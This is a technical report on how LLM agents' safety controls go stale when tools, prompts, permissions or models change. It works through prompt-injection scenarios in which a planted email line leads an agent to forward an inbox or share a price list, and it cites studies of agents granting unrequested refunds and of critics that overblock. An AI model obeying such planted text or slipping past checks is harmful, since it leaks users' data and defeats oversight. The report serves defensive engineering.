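# Keeping safety controls for LLM agents up to date as their tools, prompts and permissions change

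## Agents, their harnesses and their safety controls

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that takes actions through software instead of only writing text. It may search an inbox, open a file, send a message or run a command, then read the result and continue until the task is done. The model chooses each action. Everything else that makes it an agent is called the harness: the instructions, tools, memory, permissions and skills (saved procedures for particular jobs), and the code that runs them. A safety control is any part of this system meant to prevent unsafe actions. It may be a sentence in the instructions, a rule in code that blocks certain payments, a second model that checks the first one's choices, or a person who has to click "approve".

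Developers often add tools and reword prompts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that also update their own memories, tool definitions and workflows as they work. Both kinds of change can leave an agent's safety controls out of date.

The vocabulary is new, and many writers use "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of confusion over the two terms. *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, treats the harness as the support structure outside the model that lets it carry out tasks. The engineer Osmani gives a more concrete list in *Agent Harness Engineering*, including prompts, tools, sandboxes, feedback loops and recovery paths. The description in *SafeHarness*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), is probably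 the most useful for safety because it explains how the harness controls the model, by determining what information the system stores, what it retrieves, and what the model sees at each step.

### One tool call, from request to effect

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" specifies. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at once: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a definition of each available tool, giving its name, description and parameters. The model cannot search the emails itself, so it outputs a structured proposal to call `search_emails` with Alice as the sender and that title as the subject. The harness runs the search and adds the resulting text to the context, and the model takes its next turn.

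In her email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle and reads twenty recent emails. One of them contains a stranger's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. That instruction is now in the model's context with everything else, and the model proposes a `send_email` call with the whole inbox as the body. If the harness runs the call, the inbox goes to that address. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, as the user wanted, and the user may never notice that anything else happened.

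Lin and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop. At step *k*, the harness gives the model *M* a context *c*ₖ, and the model returns a response *r*ₖ = *M*(*c*ₖ). If *r*ₖ contains a tool call, the harness executes it in the environment (the files, accounts and networks within the agent's reach) and merges the result into the next context, *c*ₖ₊₁. Otherwise, the response is the final answer. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, calls, results and answer.

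A control can act at several points on this path, starting with the instructions. A developer can tell the model in the system prompt to treat the contents of emails as information and never as orders, or can leave `send_email` off the tool list for a task that does not need it.

A control can also act on what the agent reads. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that scans incoming text for the typical phrasing of an attack, and the harness drops any web page that the classifier flags. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that masks only the instructions that conflict with the user's request and keeps the rest of the text. In the example, either filter would have to catch the stranger's line before it reached the model.

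A control can also act after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness executes it. Shi and colleagues put their control here because every outside effect of the agent passes through a tool call, and because a call has a fixed form (a name and typed arguments) that ordinary code can check, unlike the model's free-form reasoning. In their example, no rule allows `send_email`, so the harness refuses the call and returns an error, and the agent moves on to the Slack message. *StepGuard* (2026) uses the same point for a guard, a separate model that judges whether an input, action or result is safe.

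A tool call can return text and change the outside world. The agent reads the returned text in its next step, and the same filters apply to it. Changes to the outside world are harder to deal with. Lin and colleagues have the harness save checkpoints and roll the environment back after it detects an attack. This can restore a deleted file but cannot recall a sent email.

### Persuading the model and binding it

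These controls differ in a way that matters more than their position. Some of them persuade the model: they put text in front of it and rely on it to comply. Others bind it, because code outside the model carries out the decision whatever the model's output. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, build their harness from both. Its system prompt and its "safety memory", a store of lessons from failures that earlier revisions did not fix, reach the model as text. Its rule bank and its tool rules attach conditions to interventions such as blocking a call or sanitising an input. (A warning is on the list of interventions too, and a warning presumably still leaves the choice to the model.)

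Written instructions can persuade a model to act safely, but an attacker can use text to persuade it too. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The developer's instructions therefore compete with any that an attacker inserts into the same context. Even without an attacker, a small change of wording can lead the model to a different decision. A permission rule, which is code that allows or blocks a tool call, gives the same result for the same call every time.

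*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two limits of binding in its discussion of Progent: rules about tool calls don't stop attacks on the agent's written answers, and their guarantees hold only if someone has written the rules correctly and completely. In *DRIFT*, Li and colleagues give an example of an attack on the written answer, in which an injected line tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel. No tool call departs from the plan, so the attack breaks no rule about tool calls. Writing the rules correctly is difficult because the right rule depends on the task. The agent has to send an email when the user says "email Alice an update", but sending one when the user says "summarise my unread mail" could leak data. A rule loose enough for both tasks stops few attacks, while a rule strict enough for the second prevents the agent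 from doing the first.

Guards fall in between, because the harness can enforce a guard's verdict as strictly as any rule, but the verdict comes from a model that can be wrong and has often just read the attacker's text. Lin and colleagues therefore use a model only for calls that rules can't settle. A deterministic score approves low-risk calls and blocks high-risk ones, and a judge model handles those in the middle. If the judge's result is uncertain, a further prompt asks whether the call more likely came from the user's intent or from an injection. Human approval is also binding and is often the best-informed control, but an agent saves its user little work if the user has to approve every call.

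The word "policy" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. In security papers it means a set of rules. Shi and colleagues, for example, use it for a list of rules about which tool calls the agent may make. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is whatever maps situations to actions, which in an agent is the language model. Qu and colleagues use both senses, with a "base LLM policy" that stays frozen and a "Tool Policy" that their method edits. "Updating the policy" can therefore mean changing a line in a file or retraining a neural network. This report uses "safety policy" for the statement of what an agent may and may not do, which the controls apply, and "model" for the part that chooses the actions.

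### Harmful requests and prompt injection

Studies of agent safety mostly test against one of two dangers. The first is a user who makes a harmful request. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests this case; one task tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. Nobody has tampered with anything the agent reads, so the only issue is whether the model declines or a control stops the agent.

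In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads, like the line in the stranger's email. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, also plant instructions in tool definitions and skills, and Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert false entries into the conversation history. Tool definitions and skills deserve particular suspicion because they are parts of the harness, and the model receives them as part of its own setup.

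In the DTap paper, Chen and colleagues call the two dangers the direct and the indirect threat model, and they let a malicious user add injections to a harmful request. Some writers call it "direct prompt injection" when a user's own message overrides the system prompt. In work on agents, "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind.

A control that works against one danger may be useless against the other. Rules that confine the agent to what the user's task requires will stop it from forwarding the inbox, since the user never asked for that. Stopping the passport order, which the user did ask for, also requires prohibitions that apply to every task.

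Agents can also cause harm through their own mistakes, without an attacker. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes mistakes such as emailing "John" when several contacts have that name, or switching off every fire alarm in a building because an instruction seemed to call for it.

### Attack success rate and utility

The usual measure of danger is the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It is paired with utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure both benign utility, the share of user tasks solved when nobody attacks, and utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. By these definitions, the run in which the inbox leaks but the Slack summary still arrives counts as both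 a successful attack and a failure of utility under attack.

Neither attack success rate nor utility means much alone. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Weak models can also have low attack success rates because, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, they often fail to complete the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions. If the attack success rate falls after a change to the controls, the controls may have improved or the agent may have become worse at everything, and one has to check utility to know which.

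For harmful requests, Andriushchenko and colleagues address this by grading how much of the task the agent completes, so a clumsy attempt scores lower than a competent one. They also pair each harmful task with a harmless version. For the passport order, the harmless version asks the agent to find the official consular website and report a lost passport. An agent that refuses both is avoiding the topic of passports rather than the harm.

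Utility in turn depends on the legitimate tasks in the test. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentDyn* that outside text in the common test sets rarely contains an instruction worth following, so a defence can ignore every instruction there while losing little utility. On a real checkout page, an agent may need to follow an instruction such as "please log in first". They also count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that require the agent to revise its plan along the way, so the test set favours defences that hold the agent to its original plan. Measured utility also depends on how a test scores requests for permission. DRIFT asks the user for permission when it cannot reconcile a risky call with the user's request, and the paper's tests count each such question as a refusal, although a real user might have said yes.

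### The test sets

AgentDojo tests prompt injection in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Its first version pairs 97 user tasks with the attacker goals in the same setting, giving 629 attack cases. After each run, code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

AgentDyn follows the same design with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. It has 60 user tasks and 560 attacked cases. Each task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

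Agent-SafetyBench covers the widest range of situations. Its 2,000 cases are set in 349 simulated environments and divided evenly among eight categories of risk, from data leaks to physical harm. A language model scores the trajectories, so the scores contain some error.

AgentHarm covers only harmful requests. It has 110 base tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, or 440 tasks counting variations in detail and hints.

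DecodingTrust-Agent, or DTap, comes from a group that includes staff of the company Virtue AI. It simulates more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its 6,682 tasks cover harmful requests, injections and harmless work for measuring utility.

### The defences that serve as baselines

Researchers repeatedly compare revised controls with the same five existing defences. One of these, CaMeL, is described by Li and colleagues in *AgentDyn* as translating the user's task into a fixed program and running it under strict controls on where data may flow. Several of the *AgentDyn* researchers also built DRIFT, a rival to CaMeL.

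DRIFT's planner writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for their arguments, before the agent reads any outside data. If the agent departs from this plan, a validator allows read-only calls and checks riskier ones against the user's intent. The filter described earlier cleans whatever the tools return.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about tool names and arguments. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether a change permits anything new. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but any expansion needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

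SafeHarness has one layer of defence for each phase of an agent's step. The layers filter inputs, verify decisions, restrict tools and restore earlier states. They are connected, so detecting an attack also tightens the agent's tool privileges. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, combines an input classifier with an auditor and a code checker. The auditor checks the model's reasoning for signs that its goal has shifted, and the code checker looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

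Researchers use these defences as fixed controls, which stay the same when the agent, its tasks or its environment changes. Co-evolving controls are revised repeatedly, either alongside the agent or in response to evidence of how it behaves. Progent and DRIFT fit the "fixed" label only loosely, since both revise their rules during a task. However, the machinery that produces the rules stays the same, and neither design includes a step that applies lessons from one task's failures to the next task. Qu and colleagues seem to have found Progent hard to classify, since their introduction cites it among mechanisms that are often static after deployment, while their results table lists it under "Evolved".

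## Finding which controls a change affects

To know when a control may need revising, a team needs a log of every change to the agent and a list of what each control depends on. Someone should review a control whenever a change affects anything on its list. A computer can check for this instantly, but writing the list is much harder, because a control often depends on things that its own text doesn't mention. For example, a rule about one tool may work only if no other tool does the same job.

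### What each kind of change can break

The main risk of adding a tool is to controls written for other tools, because the new tool may offer a way around them. It can also cause rules that identify tools by name to match the wrong tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, is a standard that lets outside programs, called servers, offer tools to agents. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. Two servers may therefore each offer a tool called `search`, and a permission rule written for one may apply to both.

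Removing a tool leaves behind rules that no longer apply to anything. These are harmless until a new tool takes the old name and inherits the old permission. Removal can also take away a control, if the agent used that tool to ask a person for approval.

A tool can also keep its name while its definition changes. A rule that checks the `recipient` of an email stops working properly if the server renames that parameter to `to`, and it misses some recipients if the server adds a `bcc` parameter. A new description can change when the model chooses the tool. Even a one-word edit may matter, because definitions can carry annotations, such as a flag marking the tool as read-only. According to a blog post on these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client (the software on the agent's side) might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool from a trusted server. Turning on that flag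 could therefore remove an approval step. If only the tool's behaviour changes, every check on the call gives the same result as before, even though the call now does something else.

Editing the system prompt affects the controls that rely on the model following instructions. Someone shortening the prompt may delete a safety instruction, or a new line such as "finish the task without interrupting the user" may undercut an older instruction to ask before deleting files. Some guards also depend on the prompt, because they check actions against the prompt's description of the agent's job.

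Widening a permission lets the same call access more, even if the tools and rules stay the same. If a file-reading tool could open one project folder and can now open the whole company drive, a control that treated its results as harmless is out of date. In MCP, widening a permission can also add tools, because a server may offer more of them to a caller with broader authorization.

A new memory or skill is text that the model will read later, perhaps long after the filter on incoming material could have caught a planted instruction. A skill can also combine individually permitted calls into a sequence that nobody reviewed. Agents that write their own memories and skills make such changes during ordinary work, with no release for anyone to inspect.

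Replacing the model leaves the harness unchanged, but it can change how well every written instruction works and which attacks are dangerous. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, ran the same attacks on three models. Without added controls, planting a time-wasting puzzle in retrieved text succeeded in 34.5% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra and in none against Grok-4.3. In a test of leaks from a company database, Grok-4.3 did worse, with an average exposure of 16.3% compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6-Terra. A team that drops a control because its current model doesn't need it may well need that control after switching models.

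### An invented example: the office assistant

The following example is invented. A company runs an assistant that searches employees' mail, reads their files and sends email. A permission rule blocks `send_email` whenever a recipient's address is outside the company. An update then adds a tool that creates public links to files. The record of the change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
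| Version | Assistant 14 to assistant 15 |
| Kind of change | Tool added, permission widened |
| Tool | `create_share_link(file, audience, notify)` |
| Effect | Opens a file to the chosen audience; the file service emails the link to every address in `notify` |
| Default audience | Anyone with the link |
| Account permission | From "read files" to "read and share files" |
| Possible recipients | Anyone, inside or outside the company |
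| Reversal | Staff can revoke a link but can't recall downloaded copies |

Suppose a supplier's email contains a planted line telling the assistant to share the current price list with an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, it can call `create_share_link` with that address in `notify`. The permission rule checks only `send_email`, so the harness runs the call and the price list leaves the company.

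A dependency table sets each control beside the assumption behind it:

| Control | What it takes for granted | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule blocking `send_email` to outside addresses | Data can leave only through `send_email` | Incomplete: files can leave through links |
| Guard that checks the text of outgoing mail | Data leaves as text in the assistant's own messages | Incomplete: the file service sends the link, so the guard never receives it |
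| User approval for mail with attachments | Files leave as attachments | Incomplete: a link is not an attachment |
| Instruction in the system prompt: "Never email company files to outsiders" | The model will apply "email" to other ways of sending | Uncertain until someone tests it |
| Filter that removes planted instructions from incoming mail | Outside text arrives through the mail search | Unaffected, but a miss now costs more |

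Matching by tool name would have found none of this, because the rule mentions `send_email` and the update touches `create_share_link` and an account permission. The two would match only if the rule's entry included its unstated assumption that no other tool sends data outside. The "Effect" line is therefore probably the most important one in the record. A team can label its controls by the effects they are meant to limit, such as sending data out, deleting it or spending money, and review every control with a matching label when a tool with that effect is added. This will flag some controls that turn out to be fine, but an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed one. The team then has a short list of controls to test and, as with the rule here, to rewrite.

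### Tool lists that change without notice

The company in the example made the update itself, so it could record it. An MCP server may belong to someone else, who can change its tools at any time without the company releasing anything. Under the MCP specification, the set of tools "MAY change over time", but a server must not vary the list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. Two clients with the same authorization should therefore receive the same list at the same moment.

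A server can declare that it sends notifications when its list changes. If it does, the specification recommends that it notify clients, but only those that have opened a stream and requested this kind of message. The July 2026 revision introduced this opt-in (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The notification doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with a saved copy.

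Every tool list also includes how long the client may treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's sample response. The Model Context Protocol's caching rules describe this time as an estimate, and a server may change its list before the time is up. According to the protocol's guide for Python developers, clients can choose whether to use it.

Clients may also ignore the notifications they receive. In a bug report titled *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a small test server that starts with one tool, adds another and sends the notification. The new tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user reports the same behaviour in Claude Code. Ignoring a notification can be unsafe even though it delays new tools. The model may keep using an outdated description of a tool the server has already changed, and the new list arrives at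 the next restart without any sign that it is new.

The specification does require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that clients show users which tools the model can reach, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, and display a tool's inputs before calling it. It lets clients decide whether to compare a new definition with the approved one, and whether to ask for approval again when the two differ. According to the protocol's blog post, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust. With those clients, a user who installs a server has in effect accepted whatever tools it offers later.

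### Pinning an approved definition

A client can close part of this gap by pinning each approved definition. It uses a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, and finding another text that gives it is infeasible in practice. When a reviewer approves a definition *d*₀, the client stores *H*(*d*₀). Each time the client fetches the list again, it computes *H*(*d*₁) for the definition *d*₁ it receives. If *H*(*d*₁) ≠ *H*(*d*₀), the client withholds the tool from the model until someone has reviewed the difference.

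Before hashing a tool definition, the client should write it in a standard form, with fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless reordering doesn't raise an alarm. The hash has to cover the description and annotations as well as the name and parameters, since the model reads the description and a control may depend on an annotation. The client also has to fetch every page of a long list, or the tools on later pages will appear to have been removed. It should keep the full text of the approved definition too, because comparing hashes can't show what changed.

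Pinning does not detect when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't. In the office example, suppose that when the company approved `create_share_link`, the audience defaulted to "people in this company", but the definition didn't mention this default. If the file service later changes the default to "anyone with the link", the definition and its hash stay the same, but every call that omits the audience now makes a file available to anyone with the link. The call itself doesn't protect against this, because it includes the tool's name and arguments but not the version of the definition that the client approved.

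For a tool that runs on the company's own machines, the team can also pin the program by hashing its code and the packages it uses. This doesn't work for a remote server, because its operator controls the code. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its output and recommends that clients check results against it. This check catches results with the wrong structure, such as a missing field. It misses a change that makes links public instead of limited to colleagues, because both kinds of link have the same structure. To find that change, the team needs a test that creates a link and tries to open it from outside the company.

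### MAS-Guard and new tools

MAS-Guard, an Oracle system for applications with one or several agents, allows new tools to be registered without a check in the version that Kachuee and colleagues tested. The system treats the registration of a tool as a separate event, like a user message or a tool call. For each event, a local layer selects the guards that apply and runs them in parallel. But none of the three guards in the tested version applies to registrations, and the local layer allows any event to which no guard applies.

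One of the guards would review the first call to `create_share_link` even if nobody had updated any controls, because it reviews every proposed call unless the tool's definition marks the tool as read-only. Tools with a missing or malformed annotation are not exempt. If the call came from the planted line in the supplier's email, the guard should find that the user never asked for it, and the harness would then ask the user to confirm. This is an advantage of tying a control to an effect (changing something) instead of a tool's name. The company still needs its own rule, because the guard checks whether an action fits what the user wants, not whether the destination is permitted. It also lets unclear cases pass. If an employee asks the assistant to share the price list with a customer, the guard has no grounds to block the call.

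Company rules belong in MAS-Guard's other layer, where a developer writes a "charter" for each agent. A charter lists what the agent may send and receive and which capabilities are in or out of scope. The tested version has seven named capabilities, including code execution, internet access and persistent memory. None of them clearly corresponds to making a file public, so the office update might not violate the charter. The developer could still write a prohibited topic in plain language for a guard to apply, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

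Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six task sets with three models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 4.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3. Utility fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. The attack figures are averages over all cases. Just over a third of the attacked cases use the time-wasting puzzle, which the local guards stopped completely for the two models vulnerable to it.

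These results provide little evidence about changing agents, because the tests didn't add or alter tools after the charters were in place. The coded checks, which compare routes, message formats and capabilities with the charter, contributed little. Alone, they lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The local guards alone lowered it to 7.8%. Kachuee and colleagues note that many of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. Testing the checks on an agent that had gained a capability since its charter was written would be fairer.

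An AI coding agent wrote the charters for these tests from each test set's documentation and some sample tasks, so drafting a new charter after every update may take little effort. The developer still has to review each draft, and Kachuee and colleagues warn that an incomplete or overly permissive charter leaves unsafe behaviour unconstrained.

### Persona Guardrail and lists built from code

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Uber to guard production agents that often receive new prompts, tools, APIs and data sources. A language model reads the agent's code and product requirements and drafts an allowlist of plain-language descriptions of the requests the agent should handle. A guard then compares each user message and each final answer with the list.

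In the design Pal and colleagues chose, the list is separate from the guard, so a team can edit the list when the agent changes and leave the guard as it is. They also tried training a guard on examples from each agent, but it did worse on new agents and when an agent's functions changed, so it would have needed regular retraining. Comparing messages with stored examples meant maintaining a separate collection for every agent. New functions, new attacks, shifts in what users ask for and confirmed mistakes can each prompt a revision to the list, and people review each revision before it takes effect.

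The guard's test set has 2,076 messages written for four imaginary assistants, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel, plus 104 harmful requests adapted from AgentHarm. The main comparison uses 2,000 of the messages and leaves out those that mix a legitimate request with an improper one. Below, "out of scope" describes a request or answer that falls outside the assistant's job, even if it is harmless.

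| What the guard receives | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist revised once after errors | 95.9% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist alone caught 87.2% of the openly hostile messages but only about one in seven of the out-of-scope ones. The office assistant's rule has a similar weakness because it prohibits one known route and allows all others. The comparison is loose, since Pal and colleagues tested descriptions of messages, not rules about tool calls. Still, it supports stating what an agent is for, especially when nobody can predict which tool will be added next.

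Revising the allowlist also improved accuracy on messages that were not used in the revision. Each version of the list was scored on a different one of three separate parts of the data, and accuracy rose from 91.9% for the first version to 96.1% for the second and 96.7% for the third. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%, "across various agents".

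None of these tests changes an agent's tools or prompts and then measures whether the allowlist still matches them. The test set couldn't easily show this, since its labels come from the same allowlist that the guard applies. If an agent gained a function and nobody updated the list, the labels and the guard would be out of date in the same way, and accuracy would look as high as before. The paper describes the model reading the agent's code, the step that could detect a new tool, only as part of initial deployment. An obvious extension would be to repeat this step after each update and compare the new list with the old one.

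Persona Guardrail doesn't inspect tool calls, and Pal and colleagues did not test it against indirect prompt injection. An employee might ask the office assistant to summarise the week's mail and get a good summary, while the line planted in the mail also caused the assistant to create a share link. Both the request and the summary would match the allowlist.

### Signs of a missed dependency

Comparing the tool names in the rules with the agent's current tool list can reveal some missed dependencies. Names found only in the rules belong to tools that no longer exist, and names found only in the tool list belong to tools without a rule. A renamed tool produces both mismatches, because its old name has a rule and its new name doesn't. MAS-Guard does a similar check before a run, rejecting any route to or from an unregistered agent. The same check for tools would take a few lines of code and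 could run whenever the tool list changes.

The default determines what happens to a tool that has no rule. Progent refuses a call that no rule allows, so a forgotten tool fails visibly and someone has to decide whether to allow it. If the default is to allow, the tool works and nobody has a reason to check it. The office assistant ran `create_share_link` on its first day because the harness allowed everything that the rules didn't block. But refusing by default makes every new tool useless until someone writes a rule for it, and a team in a hurry may write a very broad one.

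Two tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, and comparing names won't reveal this. The protocol's blog post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it out. The post cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so no single server's operator can know whether the combination is safe.

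A team can check for this by giving each tool whichever of the labels "private", "untrusted" and "external" apply, then combining the labels of all the tools in a session. Before the update, the office assistant's mail search had the labels "private" and "untrusted", and the permission rule limited `send_email` to recipients inside the company, so no tool had the label "external". The share-link tool added that label, which gave the session all three even though the mail search hadn't changed.

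The labels have to come from someone the team trusts, because a server can give false descriptions of its tools. MCP's existing annotations don't cover all three properties, and in March 2026 five proposals for new or related annotations were still open. The check is also too coarse for many useful office assistants, which will have all three labels from the start, so it would always flag them. To detect later changes, their teams would have to record which data each tool can read and which destinations it can reach.

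## Measuring what a change does under the old controls

A list of suspect controls helps a team decide where to look. To find out whether any of them has stopped working, the team has to run the updated agent under the existing controls and compare the results with the old agent's.

### The paired test

The team gives the old and new agents the same tasks under the old controls and records what each agent does. Everything except the update should stay the same, including the model, the starting state of the accounts and files, and the scoring method. Some tasks are ordinary work, and others contain an attack or a harmful request. The team runs the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, so that any data an agent leaks, such as a price list, can't reach anyone.

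The team counts unsafe actions and completed work separately because old controls can let new harm through or block useful work. In the office example, the new share-link tool gets around the rule that blocks outside email. If the company's rules instead refused every tool missing from an approved list, an employee who wanted to send a colleague a link to some slides would get a refusal, even though the update was meant to allow that work. A combined score, such as utility minus attack success rate, can hide the lost work because it stays the same if both fall by ten points.

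The old tasks aren't enough for this test, since nobody wrote them with a share-link tool in mind. The team also needs attacks that could exploit the new tool and jobs that require it. The old agent can't do those jobs under any controls, so it makes a poor comparison. It is better to compare the new agent with itself, with the controls switched off. A full test therefore has four sets of runs, covering each agent with and without the controls. If *U* is utility, the cost of the controls for a given agent is

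cost = *U*(without controls) − *U*(with controls).

If the controls reduce utility more for the new agent than for the old one, the update has made the controls more obstructive. The difference in unsafe actions between runs without the controls and runs with them measures the protection they provide. Without the uncontrolled runs, a team can't tell whether a control blocks too much or the update made the agent worse at its job.

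Comparing results task by task gives more information than comparing totals. Suppose that in 100 attacked tasks the old agent takes an unsafe action in 6 and the new agent in 11. The new agent may have failed 8 tasks that the old agent handled safely, and safely handled 3 that the old agent failed. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 11 tasks where the outcomes differ. If the update had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Someone should still read the eight new failures, because even one leak through `create_share_link` reveals a real gap.

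If no unsafe action occurs in *n* independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 tasks.

### The same model in a different harness

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether safety comes mostly from a model's training, which would be a reason to skip the test when an update leaves the model unchanged. Six models answered the same questions in four setups. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, ReAct, it could reason in steps and call simple tools such as a calculator. The third added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the draft answer before the first copy finished it. The fourth, map-reduce, split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate model call, and combined the answers in a final call. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, correct refusals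 and sycophancy, meaning siding with an opinion because the user holds it. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as negligible. ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin, but map-reduce fell 7.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the six models and also built most of the test software, but the fall for map-reduce is still 5.6 points without it.

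These averages combine very different results for individual models. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 15.5 points for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, but raised it by just under a point each for Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the sycophancy questions alone, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A team can't rely on somebody else's finding that a harness is harmless, because the finding may not hold for its own model.

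The critic is a good example of a control that is too cautious. Some passages in the bias test don't contain the answer, so the right response is that it cannot be determined. The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage did contain the answer. In a follow-up with all six models, Gringras found that forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test by between 2.3 and 22.0 points and pushed answers toward "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

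However, much of the map-reduce result seems to come from the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and splitting them up removed the answer options, so the separate calls answered open questions and the final call had to match their answers to the original options. Gringras put the options back into every call and reran 200 questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. These shares are only a rough guide to the effect of format, because restoring the options also changed the rest of the prompt.

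Another experiment compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions without splitting the questions up. Models scored higher on the open versions, by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. The experiment used an answer key to score the multiple-choice answers and a language model to judge the open ones, so the gaps reflect the scoring as well as the models' behaviour.

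An update that changes the form of an agent's output can therefore change its safety score even if the agent behaves the same way. The scoring method can affect the score just as much. Gringras calculates that counting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Teams can avoid some of these errors by checking what the agent changed in its environment, such as whether a file became public. They should also read a sample of trajectories from before and after the update.

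All of Gringras's benchmarks score answers to questions. The results are good evidence that a harness can change measured safety while the model stays the same, but they don't show how often an update to an agent's tools leads to a leak or a bad payment.

### Agents that change their own harness

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of agents that change as they work. It uses the term "misevolution" for such changes when they have harmful results that nobody intended, and distinguishes four things that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Every model tested became less safe after it was retrained on data it had generated itself. Changes to the memory, tools and workflow happen in the harness.

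Shao and colleagues' clearest before-and-after result concerns memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and stored the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies in context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The two later figures add up to 75%, so in the other 25% of cases the agent presumably neither refused nor produced code that met the test's standard for success. A team that recorded only successful attacks would miss those cases, even though a more capable model might well succeed in them.

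Memory can also lead an agent to take harmful actions that its rules permit. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience linked an action to good feedback. In one, a customer-service agent learns that refunds please customers and starts to offer them to people who haven't asked. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the action with the best record over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. A permission rule that allows refunds would not stop this, since each refund is an ordinary call.

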